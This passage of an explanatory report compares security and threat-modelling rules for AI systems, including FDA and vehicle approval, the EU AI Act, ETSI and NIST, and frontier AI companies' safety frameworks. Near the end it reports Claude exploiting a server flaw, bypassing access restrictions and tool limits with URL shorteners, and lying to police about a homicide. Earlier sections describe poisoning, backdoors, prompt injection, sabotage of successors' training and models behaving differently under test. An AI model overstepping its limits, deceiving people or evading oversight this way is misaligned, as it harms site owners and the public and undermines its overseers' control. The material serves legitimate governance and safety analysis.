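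The usual objection to lists is that they go out of date, and Annex 5 supports this. The January 2025 text includes three sets of amendments but still has nothing specific to machine learning. Carmakers may also spend most of their effort on the 67 examples, because the authority is certain to check them.

However, written guidance can also be slow to finalize and update. The FDA issued final guidance on premarket cybersecurity in 2014 and didn't replace it until 2023. Its draft guidance on AI devices was still unfinished 20 months after publication. Letting companies choose their own method allows well-informed ones to move quickly, but does little for those waiting for the regulator to tell them what to look for.

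For AI products, the best arrangement is probably a short compulsory list of threats, a duty to look beyond it, and an explanation of the method used. Regulation 155 already has the first two, but its list needs entries for machine learning. The FDA already asks for the explanation, and the seven risks in its draft, with prompt injection added, could start a list. Such a list would make some serious omissions much harder to defend, though it wouldn't in itself make an analysis good.

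### How often security stops an approval

Neither set of rules gives a figure for how many products fail on security grounds. Makers of most devices that rely on substantial equivalence now apply to the FDA through an electronic form. The agency puts an application on hold if the security section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which doesn't give the frequency of such holds. A hold at that stage shows that the paperwork was incomplete, not that the device is insecure.

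Under Regulation 155, authorities have to tell one another when they refuse a vehicle type. They also upload their approvals to a secure database. The regulation doesn't require them to publish the refusals or the approvals.

Even a reliable refusal rate would be hard to interpret. The FDA encourages companies to discuss security with it early in development, so a company may fix a serious problem before applying. A low rate could then mean that the approval process was working well or that reviewers were too lenient. The number of serious weaknesses that reviewers found and makers had missed would be more informative.

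### When an approved medical device changes

Only some changes to a medical device need a new application. Section 524B applies to those that do, even if the FDA first authorised the device before the law took effect. The amount of security documentation the FDA wants depends on the change.

The maker should supply the full set of documents for changes that may affect security, such as new ways of connecting to the device, different encryption, or a new process for delivering updates. A shorter set is enough for changes that are unlikely to affect security. The FDA's examples include new materials, a new sterilisation method, and "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". For these changes, the maker refers to its existing plan for handling vulnerabilities, says whether there are any critical vulnerabilities, describes any serious ones it has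 fixed, and provides a software list.

That last example makes sense for ordinary software but is risky for machine learning. Retraining can completely change a model's behaviour without changing its architecture or connections. If someone poisoned the new training data, the most important security change is in the weights. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but that doesn't cover a backdoor nobody has noticed. A company that retrains a model should therefore explain how it protected the new data, even if the short set of documents doesn't require it.

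The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device, which lets the company make the changes described in the plan, such as retraining the model, without a new application for each one. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the latest final version to 18 August 2025.

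A company selling the X-ray tool might use such a plan for its quarterly retraining. The plan would naturally require each new model to perform at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test scans. That would catch many accidental faults, but a backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests, so the plan should also include the hospital's checks on corrections and on each new model. Nobody who can submit corrections should be able to edit the test scans.

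The plan needs to include these conditions from the start because the FDA won't review each new model before it reaches patients. A poisoned update could also spread much further than in the worked example, since the company would send it to all its customers. The plan wouldn't cover every change, so the company would have to check whether it needed a new application before reconnecting the drafting program or taking scans from a new source.

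### When an approved vehicle changes

A carmaker's three-year certificate covers its processes for managing security. Each vehicle type needs a separate approval, which depends on the certificate. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the authority must reconsider the approvals that relied on it and may withdraw them. The authority can also check the carmaker's processes at any time.

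Carmakers must report to the authority at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that their controls still work. If the report or the carmaker's response to a problem isn't good enough, the authority may withdraw the certificate. For a car with a machine-learning model, the report would be a natural place to mention new evasion attacks on similar models, even if nobody has used them against that car.

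A carmaker must tell the authority about any modification that affects the vehicle's security performance or the documents supporting the approval. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, or assess the vehicle again and ask for more tests. It then confirms the approval, extends it to the modified vehicle, or refuses.

Retraining also complicates vehicle approval. UNECE defines a vehicle type partly by its electronic architecture and external interfaces, and a retrained model may change neither, yet it could make the car easier to fool with a sticker. The carmaker has to report such a change in security performance, but will know about it only if it repeats its evasion tests on the new model. Before the first approval, the carmaker and the authority should therefore agree which tests to repeat after retraining and how much worse a result has to be to require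 a report.

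## Security rules for AI systems in general

Some security rules apply to AI systems regardless of sector, not just to medical devices and vehicles. In Europe, these include a voluntary standard for AI security and two laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. In the US, federal agencies have to authorise their own information systems. All of these rules call for some threat analysis, but for many commercial systems, nobody outside the company has to read it before release.

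### ETSI's baseline standard

The most specific of these rules is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the European standards body ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Each principle has provisions for developers, "system operators" who deploy a system, or "data custodians" who control its data. Fabrikam, which built its report writer for its own use, would be both a developer and an operator.

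In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under Principle 3, on threats and risks, developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". The next sentence only recommends that threat modelling include regular reviews and address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

A company could therefore claim to meet Principle 3 with a threat model that left out membership inference. Another provision partly closes this gap by requiring systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which ETSI defines as attempts to cause errors or unintended outcomes with specially crafted inputs. That definition covers evasion and poisoning, but it may not cover membership inference, because the attacker may only need to study the model's normal answers.

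Principle 3 also has these requirements:

- When someone adds or changes a setting, the company must use threat modelling and risk management to deal with any new security risks.
- Developers must manage the risks of functions that the system doesn't need. If Fabrikam's model can read images but the reports use only text, an attacker could hide instructions in an image for no benefit to Fabrikam.
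- Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, so that the operators can include them in their own threat models. The operators must then tell users.

Operators can consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls, so two companies could accept very different risks and both meet the standard. ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls. That warning is hard to reconcile with a duty to "withstand" attacks, given how often adaptive attackers succeed against language models. The duty can be tested only if someone first sets an acceptable attack success rate.

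### Assets, tests and conformity

The provisions on assets and testing also mix requirements with recommendations. The table includes a few related provisions from other principles.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A full list of assets and how they depend on one another | None |
| Recovery | Disaster plans that cover attacks on AI | The ability to restore a known good state |
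| Data and inputs | Checks and cleaning, repeated when user feedback leads to a new version of the model | None |
| Public training data | A record of where it came from and how the model uses it | The web address and the date of collection |
| Bought-in models | New evaluations before use, and a written reason for choosing a poorly documented model | Assurance that the supplier follows the standard |
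| Tests before release | A security assessment by the developer and tests by the operator | Independent testers with relevant skills |
| Model outputs | None | Tests of whether answers reveal private parts of the model or its training data |
| Major updates | None | New security tests, as if for a new model |

Keeping a clean copy of the model and testing it again after a major update should have been requirements, not recommendations. A disaster plan is of little use against poisoning if the company has no clean copy, and the new tests are just as important.

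The records of public data are a sensible precaution. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". If an attacker buys a web domain and replaces its contents, the developer can use the collection date to check whether it copied the page before or after the sale.

The standard requires tests but doesn't set a pass mark. ETSI describes a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating and validating systems against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to the UK news service Wired-Gov. An assessor can check from documents whether an inventory exists, but needs attack tests to judge whether a system can withstand attacks. Interpreting a claim of conformity therefore requires knowing who did the assessment, which attacks they tried and what result they counted as a pass.

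No regulator has to check compliance with EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but adoption doesn't make it law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no underlying EU directive or regulation. A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

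### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's security requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is put to one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Fabrikam's report writer isn't high-risk if it only summarises sales, but it probably becomes high-risk if Fabrikam uses it to evaluate its salespeople.

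Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the provision, names five things that security measures must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, or evasion
- confidentiality attacks
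- model flaws

The measures must cover prevention, detection and response. The list in Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, and a hostile comment in a salesperson's file arguably fits that description.

The salesperson is also an authorised user, and the general duty in Article 15 is to resist "unauthorised third parties". However, the article's list of attacks is not limited to attacks by outsiders. Fabrikam would be wise to include insiders in its threat model, because a salesperson has an obvious reason to influence their own evaluation.

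Article 9 requires the system's "provider", the company that develops it or puts its own name on it, to run the risk management process behind these measures for the system's whole life. The process starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then take measures that leave an acceptable residual risk. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, much like the acceptance criteria in a threat model.

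Neither article mentions threat modelling, but without a threat model a provider would find it hard to show that its security measures suit the risks. An ordinary threat model may not be enough, because Article 9 is about harm to people. The entry "An attacker changes the report" describes an attack on Fabrikam's data. To connect it to Article 9, Fabrikam would have to add that a salesperson could lose a bonus or a job because a colleague's hidden comment made their results look worse.

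### Who checks a high-risk system

A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale or into use. In some cases a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, must carry out the assessment.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
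| Biometric system for which those standards are missing, or that doesn't follow them in full | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| Products in Section B, such as vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own rules require; Article 15 doesn't apply directly |

Assessment of the other Annex III uses "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to SpringLex, an online copy of EU law. Fabrikam would therefore check its own documents and sign its own declaration. An authority might not read the threat model until after a complaint or an incident, so Fabrikam should keep dated versions to show what it knew at the time.

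This division doesn't match how exposed systems are to attack. A recruitment tool that reads thousands of strangers' CVs is an easy target for prompt injection, but its provider can assess it without an outside assessor. The case for self-assessment is that companies know their own systems and outside assessors are scarce, but neither point helps if the company doesn't know about the type of attack.

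For biometric systems, the provider's choice depends on harmonised standards, as the German technology organisation VDE explains. These are European standards that the EU has published as a way to meet a law's requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). If the others aren't ready when the rules take effect, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body, unless the European Commission has issued substitute specifications.

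Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The AI Act amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026) keep this option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows standards or substitute specifications for all the AI requirements, including those in Article 15.

Notified bodies can examine the training data, order more tests or run their own, and as a last resort get access to the model. This would let them look for weaknesses in data collection or labelling that a system diagram may not show. The amendments also classify notified bodies by the technologies they are qualified to assess, which matters because an expert in image classifiers may know little about prompt injection. There are separate codes for image-processing systems, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents.

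Public authorities do some of the checking themselves. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act after sale, acts as the notified body. The EU's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of some systems whose providers also developed the general-purpose model inside them, though notified bodies carry out these assessments. The AI Office also enforces the separate duties on general-purpose models.

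### When a change needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes this as a change of intended purpose or a change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

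For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for changes that the provider planned and included in the first assessment. As with the FDA's change control plans, the provider should plan attack tests as well as accuracy checks for each new version.

Systems built on a rented model are a harder case. If Fabrikam's supplier replaces the language model, Fabrikam, like a carmaker that has retrained its model, can't tell whether the change affects compliance until it repeats its tests. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of a new model and time to test it before withdrawing the old one.

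### When the AI Act's rules take effect

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 9 or 15. These articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the new dates and has been in force since 27 July 2026:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as employment and biometrics
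- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I

Systems already on sale or in use before the relevant date don't have to meet these requirements unless their design changes significantly. According to the Council of the EU, if a product is sold in many copies, only one needs to have been lawfully on the market by then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

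If Fabrikam started using the report writer to evaluate staff in November 2027, it could avoid Article 15 as long as the design stayed much the same. This exemption gives companies a reason to release systems early. It may also discourage them from redesigning an old system to fix a security weakness, because the redesign could make all the high-risk requirements apply at once.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

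The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. It excludes medical devices and vehicles that have their own security rules. Fabrikam's in-house report-writing tool would fall outside the Act, but would probably have to comply if Fabrikam sold it to other companies. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, though since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

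Manufacturers have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results from planning to maintenance. The assessment must cover the product's intended and foreseeable uses, the conditions it will operate in, the assets to be protected and how long people are likely to use it. It must also explain which of the Act's security requirements apply and how the product meets them. The manufacturer has to keep the assessment up to date and include it in the technical documentation. A threat model with a diagram, an asset list and a table linking threats to controls would provide most of what the Act requires in the assessment, although the Act doesn't use the term "threat model".

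The Act's introductory text adds that assessments of high-risk AI systems should consider AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. This matters because most of the Act's requirements deal with ordinary software security, such as secure default settings, access control and updates. A product could meet all of these requirements and still follow instructions hidden in a document.

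A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendments wrote this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. It applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers what Article 15 requires, so a declaration that addresses stolen passwords but not poisoned data isn't enough. The manufacturer has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

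For most high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's assessment procedure also covers the Cyber Resilience Act. But the Cyber Resilience Act has stricter procedures for certain "important" and "critical" products, such as firewalls. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product itself, the stricter procedure applies to the product's cybersecurity. An AI system can therefore need an outside security assessment even though its use under Annex III doesn't require one.

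### Authorisation to operate in the US government

US federal agencies usually grant an authorisation to operate through NIST's Risk Management Framework, which applies to information systems with or without AI. An agency first rates how much harm a security failure would do (low, moderate or high), then chooses a matching set of controls. Assessors check the controls and report to the authorising official, who also receives the system's security plan and a list of unfixed weaknesses with deadlines for fixing them.

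The official can authorise the system, attach conditions or refuse. Staff can prepare all the documents, but the official can't delegate the decision to accept the risk. This makes it clear who is accountable, which an EU provider's self-assessment may do less well. The agency also has to keep monitoring the system, because a new threat or a major change can reopen the decision.

NIST requires a risk assessment that identifies threats to the system. Its catalogue of controls also lists threat modelling, as an addition to developers' testing, but none of the three standard sets of controls includes it. An agency that wants a threat model from a supplier has to add that control itself. Otherwise, the named official could receive a complete set of documents that cover passwords and backups in detail but don't mention poisoned training data.

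NIST is developing "overlays" to help with this. An overlay adapts the standard controls to a particular technology or situation. NIST's concept paper of August 2025 proposed five for AI:

- using generative AI, such as a chatbot assistant
- using and fine-tuning models that make predictions
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline of the overlay for prediction models and invited comments. An agency can use such drafts to look for missing controls, but even a finished overlay is binding on a system only if the agency adopts it or a separate policy requires it.

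The Defense Department published a guide in 2025 on adapting the Risk Management Framework to AI. It doesn't create a separate approval for AI, so an authorising official still decides whether to authorise a system. In December 2025, Congress ordered the department to adopt a policy on AI security within 180 days. The policy has to cover threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. Such a policy could make AI-specific threats much harder to leave out of an authorisation than a guide alone would.

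### The rules compared

| Rule | Binding? | Threat model required by name? | Who reviews the analysis? | What follows if it is inadequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Yes, when settings change; otherwise an analysis of threats | The company, a customer or a hired assessor | The company can't properly claim to meet the standard |
| AI Act: Annex III uses except biometrics | From 2 December 2027 | No | The provider; possibly an authority later | An authority can order changes, withdraw the system or impose fines |
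| AI Act: biometrics | From 2 December 2027 | No | A notified body, unless the provider qualifies for self-assessment and chooses it | A notified body can refuse a certificate; an authority can act later |
| AI Act: products in Section A of Annex I | From 2 August 2028 | No | Whoever the product's own law requires | The manufacturer can't lawfully sell the product |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from 11 December 2027 | No, but it requires a cybersecurity risk assessment | The manufacturer, or an outside body for some products | An authority can order changes, withdraw the product or impose fines |
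| US authorisation to operate | Yes, for federal agencies | Only if the agency adds that control | Assessors, then the authorising official | The official can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the authorisation |
| NIST's AI overlays and the Defense Department's 2025 guide | Only where an agency or policy requires them | Only if an agency makes it a requirement | The same assessors and official | The official has to decide whether the gap is acceptable |

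## How AI companies use threat models in release decisions

Companies that make the most capable AI models have to consider attacks on their systems, customers who could use a model to make a weapon, and harm a model could cause that nobody asked for. Each company usually decides for itself whether these risks are low enough for release, using a document called a frontier safety policy or framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The threat models in these policies describe serious harm rather than document a system the way engineers' threat models do.

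### From a harm scenario to a release decision

A harm scenario describes an actor, the obstacle that stops them today, and the help from a model that would remove it. For example, someone with a science degree but no specialist training might want to make a biological weapon. They can find plenty of published science but lack the practical experience to use it. A model could help as an experienced colleague would, for example by explaining why an experiment failed.

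Splitting the scenario into steps shows which kind of help matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actor has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, then a 2% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, then a 10% chance of using the result before anyone notices. The chance of completing all three steps is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A model that guarantees a workable plan only doubles the overall chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.2%, while one that raises the chance of success in the laboratory from 2% to 20% multiplies the overall chance by ten. A company that tests only whether its model can write a good plan would therefore be measuring the less important kind of help.

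The company next sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for this scenario if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to acquire and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", so two assessors could disagree about the same results.

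Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, where the actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team would normally need one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists to design a weapon able to do as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place. Safeguards that stop a lone amateur may be too weak here, because a team can spend months looking for a jailbreak.

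An evaluation then has to measure how close the model is to the threshold. Written questions are cheap but measure knowledge more than practical help. A controlled trial measures practical help more directly by comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine, on a harmless task that needs similar skills. But small trials can mislead. Suppose 5 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least five of the seven successes in the model's group about 20% of the time. The company can't conclude that the model helps, and it certainly can't conclude that the model is harmless, since 25% of people succeeded with it and only 10% without it.

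Testers should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a real attacker may find a way around the refusals. They should also try hard, and since 2024 Anthropic has asked its testers to match the effort it expects from real adversaries.

If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the safeguards have to make misuse difficult again. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls against theft of the weights. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. Those exemptions need their own entry in the threat model, because an attacker could steal a trusted account or apply for one.

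The release decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the example, a filter that blocks nine out of ten useful answers doesn't bring the 1% back down to 0.1% if the actor can keep rephrasing the question. Managers choosing between general release and release only to vetted users therefore need to know how long skilled testers took to get past the filter, and whether a trick that worked on one question worked on all the others.

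### Harm that the model could do itself

In some scenarios the threat actor is the model itself, which may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic has a threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Its main near-term worry is that a model AI companies use for their own research could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

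The obstacles here are the company's own controls, such as code review, monitoring and limits on access. The evaluation has to cover both what the model can do and what it tends to do. Its tendencies are harder to test, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that every other danger arrives sooner. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in what Anthropic calls "effective scaleup", a year at double the pace would bring

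9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026. It no longer counts as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace steady. The change fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch runaway acceleration, but it also shows that a company can redefine a threshold as its models approach it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

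### Four frameworks compared

Four frameworks from leading companies differ in which harms they cover: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (updated April 2026).

| Company | Version | Main areas of severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
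| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse, including harmful manipulation; misalignment together with automated AI research |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |

OpenAI and Meta both list cybersecurity, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn how Anthropic handles that risk. OpenAI's coverage is also split between documents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would address manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring for violations. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to explain how its practices match legal requirements, and says the older framework is still "the foundation" for managing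 the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic has to describe its threat models in a Risk Report every three to six months and assess the remaining risk for each. Google DeepMind identifies capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards, while Meta starts from severe, large-scale outcomes. OpenAI has the strictest criteria for inclusion, tracking a danger only if there is a plausible threat model for it and the harm would be measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore applies only to specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure. This is a good objection for misalignment, because a danger can be real before anyone has a reliable test for it.

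At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report and decide on release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. At Google DeepMind, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before broad deployment. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

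Some AI companies' safety rules also cover models used internally. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If the company concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the public may learn of the risk only after the model has been at work for weeks. Google DeepMind expanded its oversight of internal deployments in 2025, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI's framework also covers misalignment during internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this a clear improvement, but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes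 a pilot assessment of the AI agents that all four companies use internally.

Google DeepMind can release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safety case is approved. OpenAI can release a "high risk" model if it has taken suitable steps to reduce the danger. Fortune reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Two companies with such clauses could each cite the other's release to justify its own. Anthropic's policy is more complicated because the company used to promise to stop.

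### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, listed the safeguards that each level of capability would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed that promise. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

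Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid, because nobody knows far in advance which safeguards a future model will need.

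In two cases, Anthropic still commits to delaying models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

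Neither commitment applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but an outsider can't hold it to that.

Anthropic has since voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The decision is evidence that a company can hold back without a binding promise, but a pause in general release doesn't necessarily stop the company from using the models itself.

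### Protecting the weights

Safeguards on a company's own service don't restrain someone who has stolen the weights, so the frameworks also set security goals. Several frameworks use a scale that the US research organisation RAND published in 2024, with five classes of attacker and a matching security level for each. A developer at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers up to class 3.

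| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Days of work and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | Weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency in a routine operation | A year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Years and up to $1 billion |

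The threat model should determine which security level a company needs. A company worried about amateurs making weapons mainly has to keep model weights from reaching them, while one worried that a rival state could take over its research has to plan for spies. Google DeepMind's standard for misuse risks, Security Level 2+, starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

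Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with" SL4 for models that could help design new weapons or automate AI research. For automated research, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects but does not promise to reach SL4. SL4 also falls short of one threat Anthropic wants protection against, users backed by top-tier states, because such a state could mount the kind of top-priority operation that only SL5 should stop.

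A company can also use a threat model to justify leaving some attackers out of a security standard. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard it then used for its most capable models. It reasoned that weapons misuse would require large numbers of people to get an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. This reasoning works if a thief keeps the weights secret, but less well if the thief posts them online, because a single theft would then give everybody an unguarded copy.

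### METR's review of the risk report

On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all their behaviour, and that controls would probably limit some of the damage. It also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", so the argument depends on Anthropic having identified the important ways a disaster could happen. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review might catch errors, but it isn't independent evidence, because Claude is itself a subject of the assessment.

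In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk in July 2026 as low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

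An approval based on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. If a model can't sabotage its developer's work without someone noticing, it may be safe to use even if its goals are bad. If its successor can do so unnoticed, the company needs good evidence about the successor's goals or the monitoring, the two areas that METR found weak. Under Anthropic's policy, an early safety argument may "rely heavily" on limited capabilities. The decision record for a model approved on this basis should therefore identify the capability that would invalidate the approval.

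The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a second project, for which METR had much more access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

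### Unintended actions before release

A company that completes its threat model only at release will miss harm that occurs during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of action by Claude that affected real websites or bypassed limits on its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The table pairs each kind of action with a question that a threat model of the test environment could have included.

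| What Claude did | Question for the threat model |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Can the model reach systems whose owners haven't agreed to the test? |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Can a tool meant for reading also send information? |
| Got round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee | What stops the model if a website refuses access? |
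| Used URL-shortening services to get round limits in its web-fetching tool | Does the control check where a link finally leads? |

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching a description nearby. No attacker had told the model to lie. A threat model that listed only the developer's assets would not have covered this case, since a false tip mostly harms the police and the victim's family.

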